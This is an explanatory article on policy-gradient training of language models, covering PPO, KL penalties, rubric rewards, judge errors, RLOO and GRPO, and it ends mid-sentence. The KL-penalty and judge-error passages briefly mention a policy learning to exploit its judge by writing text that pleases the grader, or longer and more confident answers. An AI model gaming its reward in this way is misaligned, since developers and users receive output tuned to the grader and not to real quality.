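# Policy-gradient methods for training language models on several criteria at once

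## Training a language model by scoring its own responses

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. For a language model, an action is an answer to a prompt. The model usually generates several answers to each prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Developers apply these methods late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early success. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

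Developers often want several qualities in an answer at once, and the qualities can conflict.

### A medical question and three criteria

Suppose a user asks, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A developer might want the answer to be correct, complete and short (say, under 40 words). A correct answer advises against ibuprofen. A complete one names the usual alternative, paracetamol, and the signs of bleeding that call for a doctor. "Yes, a normal dose is fine" is short but dangerously wrong. "No, that raises your risk of bleeding" is correct and short, but it doesn't mention paracetamol or the signs of bleeding. An answer that covers everything runs past 40 words.

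The language model in training is the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses. Write $x$ for the prompt, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response consisting of $T$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model picks each token in the light of everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

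$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A *response* is one complete answer sampled from this distribution. Many papers call it a "rollout". Each of the developer's three demands is a *criterion*. A few lines of code can count words, but correctness and completeness usually need a *judge*, a language model used to assess whether the response meets the criterion. The *reward* is the single number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. With several criteria, it is usually a weighted sum of the scores on each.

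In this example, we weight correctness at 0.5, completeness at 0.3 and brevity at 0.2. The full answer, response A, scores 0.8, and the curt refusal, response B, scores 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the policy produces only these two responses, A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. The obvious way to raise it is to differentiate and step uphill, but the reward comes out of a judge or a word counter, and neither offers a usable derivative with respect to $\theta$. The way round this takes two lines. The expectation is a sum over responses, and only the probabilities in that sum depend on $\theta$:

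$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the sum turns back into an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. Sampling a response, scoring it and multiplying the two factors gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this method, called REINFORCE, for small networks of randomly firing units. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward.

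An update that is correct on average can still be wrong most of the time. With two responses, A and B, the policy needs only one parameter, $\theta$, and the probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Williams derived an update for this kind of choice that is proportional to $r\,(a - p)$, where $a$ is 1 if the policy drew A and 0 if it drew B. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1.

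| Response drawn | Chance of drawing it | Change in $\theta$, raw reward | New probability of A | Change in $\theta$, reward minus 0.725 | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0.8) | 25% | +0.600 | 37.8% | +0.056 | 26.1% |
| B (reward 0.7) | 75% | −0.175 | 21.9% | +0.006 | 25.1% |
| Average change | | +0.019 | | +0.019 | |

With the raw reward, drawing B makes B more probable simply because its reward, 0.7, is positive. Three times out of four, the policy therefore moves away from A, the better answer. It learns to prefer A only because the updates that favour A, though rarer, are larger. The average update is much smaller than either individual update.

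The standard remedy, shown in the right-hand columns, is to subtract a *baseline* from every reward. Here the baseline is the expected reward, 0.725. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than the policy would be expected to do on that prompt. A now has an advantage of 0.075 and B of −0.025, so drawing either response pushes the policy towards A. The average change stays the same, but its standard deviation falls from about 0.34 to 0.02. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short proof that a baseline introduces no bias. A constant $b$ contributes $b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the gradient, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the response it is applied to.

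A real policy has billions of parameters and too many possible responses for anyone to compute the expected reward exactly. Algorithms have to estimate it, and much of the difference between them is in how they do that.

### PPO, clipping and the value model

For several years the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is designed to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses, because generating responses is slow. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the plain update on old data often leads to destructively large changes.

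PPO tracks the drift with a probability ratio for each token, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which starts at 1 and moves as training proceeds. With $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage, it maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token in a good response starts with probability 0.10, the objective stops increasing once that probability reaches 0.12, and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a token in a poor response with the same starting probability, this happens at 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, this limit applies only when the policy moves in the right direction. If the policy has instead made a good token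 less likely, the full gradient still applies and works to reverse the change.

On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO's objective averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though the second average was negative only because of one very bad result. Those policies were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that this removes much of the instability PPO was designed to limit. In their runs on summarisation and on helpful, harmless dialogue, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

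That finding may not hold in every setting. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With PPO's clipping, the reward rose and then collapsed. They attribute this to clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.001 can change by only 0.0002, while a probability of 0.5 can change by 0.1. When they limited the absolute change in probability instead, training was stable.

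PPO also needs an advantage for every token, so it trains a second network, the *value model* (or "critic"), to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is the final reward minus this prediction, $V(x, y_{<t})$. Before the first word of the warfarin answer, a perfect value model would predict 0.725, the baseline in the table. Once the response has named paracetamol, the prediction should rise, because the policy is evidently writing answer A. Most implementations use a refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which mixes in the value model's predictions at later tokens. This reduces noise but lets the value model's errors affect the update.

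The value model takes a lot of memory and computation. It is often as large as the policy, and PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, a reward model and a frozen reference model. The value model is also hard to train well, because it must predict the reward accurately throughout a response but the reward arrives only at the end. An easy alternative is to have the language model answer the same prompt several times and use the average reward as the estimate of what to expect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE with a baseline taken from the other responses to the prompt beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the standard recipe for training reasoning models had replaced the value network with several samples per prompt, because value networks were computationally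 demanding and unreliable.

The second reason has since weakened. Li and colleagues reproduced the well-known instability and traced it to taking many steps per batch. With one step per batch, training with a value model ran stably for hundreds of steps. Their value model learned to rank a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 96% of the time. Part of that accuracy came from recognizing hard problems, and the figure fell to about 84% among responses to the same problem. Qi and colleagues limited the value model's predictions to the possible range of the reward and stopped rescaling advantages within each batch. With one response per prompt, their method matched or exceeded a method that drew 16 per prompt, when both used the same total number of responses. Most current methods therefore omit the value model more for convenience and to save computation than because it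 has been proven not to work.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch. It does nothing to stop a thousand small moves in the same direction, and a policy that chases reward for long enough may end up writing text that pleases the judge and nobody else. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from a frozen *reference model*, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Instead of the expected reward alone, the algorithm maximises

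$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the current policy, of $\log\,(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie. The penalty was already part of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where its stated purpose was to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model.

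*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution to the penalised problem. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For the warfarin question, maximising reward alone would drive the probability of A from 25% to 100%, although A's reward is only 0.1 higher than B's. The optimal probability of A is 71% with $\beta = 0.05$ and 48% with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore changes the final policy as well as the speed of training. It also competes with the criteria, because a small difference in reward can justify only a small departure from the reference model.

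Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better results without it. However, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that unconstrained optimisation often leads to incoherent output, though it also acknowledges that the penalty limits how much the policy can improve. The source of the reward probably explains much of the disagreement. A program that checks a numerical answer is hard to exploit, so the policy can safely move far from its starting point. A judge's opinion on whether a medical answer is complete is easier to exploit, so the case for the penalty is stronger there.

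### On-policy and offline training

All of the derivations above assume *on-policy* training, in which the responses come from the current policy. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, perhaps from an earlier version of the model, a different model or people.

In practice, training can be more or less on-policy. PPO's second step on a batch uses responses from a slightly older version of the model, which is why it needs the probability ratio. Large training systems often generate responses on one set of machines while updating the model on another, so the copy generating responses lags behind. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that a KL penalty can stabilize training when that lag is large.

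Training on offline data takes less work, since no responses have to be generated or scored during training, but the data doesn't change as the policy starts making new mistakes. If the model starts recommending aspirin to patients on warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding, on-policy training will sample that answer, give it a low score and make it less likely. A dataset collected a month earlier may not contain the error.

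Much offline training uses *preference-based optimisation*, which takes pairs of responses, one labelled better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. It does not estimate an advantage. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

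## From several criteria to one reward

The warfarin example started from ready-made scores for correctness, completeness and brevity. In practice a developer has to obtain those scores and decide how to combine them, and both steps affect what the policy learns.

### Where the scores come from

The most dependable scores come from programs, which can compare a numerical answer with the known one or run code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works well in mathematics and programming but does not easily extend to criteria such as completeness.

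One alternative is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses to output a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

Another approach is to give a judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular prompt. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, in which every item is a yes-or-no question. Some judges give partial credit. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a model that does research with search tools, scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1.

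A single rubric can draw on several kinds of checker. *Rubric as Reward*, a study of logical reasoning, used programs to check the final answer, the format and the validity of each step, and a judge to assess the use of premises and the completeness of the reasoning. Developers can also train the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models scored sample responses, and the judge learned to reproduce their median score on each criterion.

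### The weighted sum

Suppose a prompt $x$ has $K$ criteria. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $c_k(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets it and 0 if not. The usual reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. If the weights are positive, the division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven. With one criterion that a program checks, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

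Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause harm. The rubric has seven items, each with an importance label. For training, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common error to avoid. The table applies these weights to two invented answers. One shows the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

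| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight | 780 mEq answer | 150 mEq answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation steps | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
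| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The dangerous answer earns 0.45, only 0.10 less than the safe one's 0.55. In a weighted sum, good arithmetic can offset a harmful recommendation unless the developer gives the other points only to safe answers.

The wording of the items also affects the reward. The full item on calculation steps calls for the answer to continue to the reduced dose, so a strict judge would fail the 780 mEq answer on that item, and its reward would drop to 0.32. The safe answer gets 0.7 for explaining the partial correction and another 0.9 for warning about overcorrection, although these two items reward nearly the same point.

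### Negative criteria

A developer can subtract points when a response makes an error or add points when it avoids one. Let $v$ be 1 if the response makes the error. Then

$$-w\,v = w\,(1-v) - w$$

so the two methods differ only by the constant $w$. That constant is the same for every response to the prompt, and it disappears when the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

The equivalence holds only if the rest of the formula stays the same. With one criterion worth +5 and another worth −4, the divisor is 1 if we add the signed weights and 9 if we add their absolute values. Dividing by 1 instead of 9 makes every difference between responses nine times as large. Raising negative totals to zero is also a problem, because a response with two serious errors can then tie with one that has five.

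A more basic mistake is to give a negative weight to a criterion that describes good behaviour. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) add up the signed points of every criterion a response satisfies. Their example rubric for a question about chest pain has three positive items, worth 2, 2 and 1, and gives −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". Read literally, a perfect answer scores 3, and the same answer with unsafe instructions added scores 5. One of the sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print has the same fault, giving −1 to an item about what the answer "must not" assume. They avoided the problem in training by phrasing every pitfall positively and giving it a positive weight.

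### One overall grade

In the other main approach, which Gunjal and colleagues call *implicit aggregation*, the judge combines the criteria itself. It reads the response together with all the criteria and their importance labels, then gives a single grade from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can account for how the criteria interact. For example, it can decide that a recommendation of 780 mEq ruins the answer no matter how good the arithmetic is. However, the developer can't see how much each criterion contributed to the grade.

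In explicit aggregation, the judge can also read the whole rubric in one call and return a separate verdict on each item. This takes fewer calls than judging each item separately, but the verdicts may influence one another.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues compared these approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Larger models used reference answers to write the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 items each. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged them. The researchers updated the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which derives each response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt.

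*Rubrics as Rewards* tested its medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its best rubric method achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on a plain 1–10 grade. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the gain was 7%. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as "concise" and "factually correct", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

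A further experiment compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain 1–10 grade | 23.9% |
| 1–10 grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall grade, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
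| Overall grade, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Overall grade, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer still improved on the plain grade by 8 points. That gain probably doesn't come entirely from a stronger model passing its knowledge to the judge, because rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9% in a similar run. When a reference answer was available, turning it into a rubric added about 4 points over showing it to the judge directly.

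Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same method, so small differences, such as the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics, may be noise. Training and the HealthBench evaluation both used rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics. The gain on GPQA doesn't have this problem, but it was much smaller.

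### Does it help to score criteria separately?

All three rubric methods in the table used a single overall grade. In the main experiments, that approach gave the strongest results overall, ahead of the explicit weighted sum. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge grades better with a list of things to look for, but it suggests that scoring each item separately and adding up the results works less well than giving one overall grade.

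The explicit sum may have lost because of its weights, which Gunjal and colleagues chose by hand and describe as potentially brittle. Importance labels seem to have added little, since a separate test gave 37.2% with them and 38.8% without. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so the less important items seemed to help. The comparison also used one small policy and a judge from 2024, and a stronger judge might handle separate criteria better.

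Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, kept separate verdicts but replaced the sum. They borrowed a model from educational testing, in which each exam question has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If a response has quality $z$, the probability that it meets criterion $k$ is

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k (z - b_k)\big)$$

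where $b_k$ is the difficulty of the criterion, $a_k$ is how sharply it discriminates and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole set of verdicts, starting from the assumption that most responses are of middling quality.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the share of criteria met was 1.7 points higher under this reward than under the weighted sum, averaged across four datasets. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run. The method also assumes that every criterion reflects a single underlying quality. That is plausible for a list of medical facts but not for completeness and brevity, which often conflict.

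*Rubric as Reward* tested separate scoring more directly by training a 3-billion-parameter model on the same verification signals, either as separate weighted criteria or as one composite. The separate criteria worked better, and the best rubric-based reward reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline. But the test had 166 questions, so the gain amounts to 11 questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 4 points.

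### The case for many criteria

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give two theoretical reasons for separate scoring in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*: it makes the reward finer and less noisy.

A pass-or-fail check has two values, and a 1–10 grade has ten. Seven yes-or-no criteria have $2^7 = 128$ combinations. Some have the same total, but the weights in the bicarbonate rubric still allow 34 different rewards. Having more distinct rewards matters most early in training, when nearly every response is flawed and the algorithm needs different rewards for a poor answer and a slightly better one.

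The count overstates the benefit, because a criterion can separate two responses only if they get different verdicts on it. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria gave the same verdict to every response in a group (the responses sampled for one prompt). At those rates, only one to three of the seven bicarbonate items would distinguish the responses. Scores on different criteria also tend to rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests the criteria measured two or three underlying qualities.

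The argument about noise is that a judge's mistakes on different criteria partly cancel out. Let $\alpha_k = w_k / \sum_j w_j$ be the normalised weights, and suppose the error on each criterion has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\tau^2 \sum_k \alpha_k^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

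When the weights are equal, the effective number of criteria $K_{\text{eff}}$ is $K$. For the bicarbonate rubric, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 6.4, so the typical error in the reward would be about 2.5 times smaller than the error on one criterion.

Bhattarai and colleagues applied the approach to about 100,000 questions drawn from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The judge could see the source passage but the policy could not. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32 responses per prompt, and its score on unseen rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for training on reference answers. Accuracy also rose by about 3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did about as well as guessing, and some of the gain could come from handling the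 format better.

These results show that rubric training can work. They don't test the argument about noise, because Bhattarai and colleagues didn't compare rubric training with using a single overall grade. They also reported only one training run and used the same judge for training and evaluation.

### Are a judge's errors independent?

Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors do not average out. If the errors on every pair of criteria have correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

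$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

However many criteria the developer adds, the variance never falls below $\rho\tau^2$.

The most relevant measurements come from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies and looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences every separate score. After he accounted for essay quality, each judge's scores on different competencies were still correlated, at 0.26 on average and ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If errors on the bicarbonate rubric were correlated at 0.26, its seven criteria would reduce noise only as much as 2.6 independent ones.

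Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo among the cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. On the bicarbonate rubric, that would raise the effective number of criteria from 2.4 to 3.4. Bhattarai and colleagues scored all the criteria in one call, the arrangement that produced more halo. Sunkavalli found that estimates of halo depend heavily on the essays and the statistical calibration, so these figures are rough. He also found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders.

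Overlapping criteria cause a related problem. Yazdani and colleagues controlled for overall quality and found that criteria with similar wording often remained correlated, while those with dissimilar wording rarely did. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore proposes weights that account for correlations between criteria.

Averaging works best on random error, which is already small. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge assess the same ten responses ten times each, and the judge's verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each item and found that individual verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.3% of the time. Most of a judge's remaining mistakes are therefore probably ones it makes consistently.

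Using more judges helps less than one might expect, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

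A consistent error matters less if it affects all the responses to a prompt equally. Sunkavalli's harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but if a judge is equally harsh on every response, the baseline removes the effect. A judge that consistently overrates confident or long answers does more damage, because those answers get a higher advantage and the policy learns to produce more of them.

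### Who trains this way

The experiments above come from companies, universities and government laboratories. Gunjal's team works at the data company Scale AI, most of Yazdani's co-authors are at Microsoft, and Bhattarai's group is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *DR Tulu* applies the method to long research reports, using a separate weighted rubric for each question.

Developers of large general-purpose models use rubrics alongside other rewards. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, on a combination of verifiable rewards and a rubric-based reward in which the model critiques its own outputs. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained specialist models in separate domains, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and merged them into one model. According to a summary of the V4 technical report by Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, DeepSeek replaced conventional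 reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with a generative reward model, in which a language model acts as the judge, and used rubrics to guide the data for it.

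## Comparing responses to the same prompt

The $G$ responses sampled for one prompt in one training step form a *group*, and their average reward can replace PPO's value model. This average always reflects the current policy. It is a single number for the whole prompt, so every token in a response receives the same advantage.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2024 under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), using an estimator that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Part of their case for dropping the value model came from an experiment on PPO. Generalised advantage estimation has a setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage uses the reward the response received, and at lower values it relies more on the value model's predictions at later tokens. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue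 with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward got steadily worse as $\lambda$ fell. The harm from errors in the value model's predictions apparently outweighed the benefit of less noise. Even at $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses the value model as a baseline, which RLOO replaces.

Using the running average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline takes less compute, but it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If the policy usually scores 0.9 on an easy prompt and the running average is 0.5, a poor response that scores 0.7 gets a positive advantage. Comparing it with other responses to the same prompt would usually give it a negative advantage.

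### Why a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased

Write $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. A constant baseline adds no bias because $\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = 0$, which follows from the probabilities summing to 1. The same is true of a random baseline $b$, provided that it is independent of $y$ once the prompt is fixed. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

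$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, s(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r\, s(y)] - \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \nabla_\theta J$$

The baseline drops out, however inaccurate it is.

The policy samples each response in a group independently, so the baseline for a response $y$ can use the rewards of the other responses, but not the reward of $y$ itself, which depends on $y$.

### Leave-one-out and the group mean

RLOO follows this rule exactly. The baseline for response $i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses:

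$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar r$, which includes $r_i$. (It then divides by the group's standard deviation.) The two baselines are closely related. The other rewards add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, and substituting this gives

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

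Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and four responses meet five, three, one and one of them. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5.

| Reward | Advantage over the group mean | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.600 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.600 | −0.4 |

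With four responses, each RLOO advantage is 4/3 of the corresponding group-mean advantage. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that including a response's own reward in the baseline biases the gradient, shrinking its average to $(G-1)/G$ of the true value for a group of $G$ responses. The average gradient still points in the right direction, so a slightly higher learning rate corrects the error. With 64 responses, the ratio of RLOO to group-mean advantages is 1.016, and the difference hardly matters.

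The factor matters more when the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, because the group mean then weakens the reward relative to the penalty, by a quarter when $G = 4$. It also matters more when group sizes differ across prompts, because the group mean gives small groups too little weight. RLOO avoids both problems.

### Why the advantages sum to zero

The advantages in a group sum to zero with either baseline, because the differences between a set of numbers and their mean sum to zero. Raising one response's reward therefore lowers the advantages of the others. In the table, the response with a reward of 0.6 has a small positive advantage. If the other three had scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, its group-mean advantage would have been −0.25, and the update would have made the same text less likely.

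Mishra and colleagues derive the size of this effect. If the rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, each group-mean advantage has variance $\frac{G-1}{G}\sigma^2$, and any two have covariance $-\sigma^2/G$, so their correlation is $-1/(G-1)$. In a group of two, the correlation is −1 because one response's advantage is the negative of the other's.

If every response in the group meets a criterion, that criterion cancels out in the same way and has no effect on the update, however much weight the developer gave it.

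If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, whether they are all perfect or all useless, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For a binary reward, *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one response is correct and $G$ is the number of responses in the group.

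| Chance that a response is correct | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 10% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Under uniform sampling with eight responses per prompt, most groups in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* were all correct or all incorrect. Tied scores are less common with rubrics, which allow many more totals.

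### The gradient as an average over pairs

The RLOO advantage is also the average difference between a response's reward and each of the others:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(r_i - r_j)$$

Each pair of responses therefore enters the gradient twice, once as $s_i(r_i - r_j)$ and once as $s_j(r_j - r_i)$, where $s_i$ is short for $s(y_i)$. Adding these together gives

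$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

Each pair pushes the policy towards the response with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. The four responses in the example make six pairs, with gaps of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the tied pair contributes nothing.

Statisticians call an average of this kind, taken over all pairs in a sample, a *U-statistic*, and have studied its errors since Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, were the first to apply that theory here. They analysed a simplified GRPO with the leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation. Gong and colleagues refined the result into an exact formula. If a training step uses $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, the mean squared error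 of the gradient is

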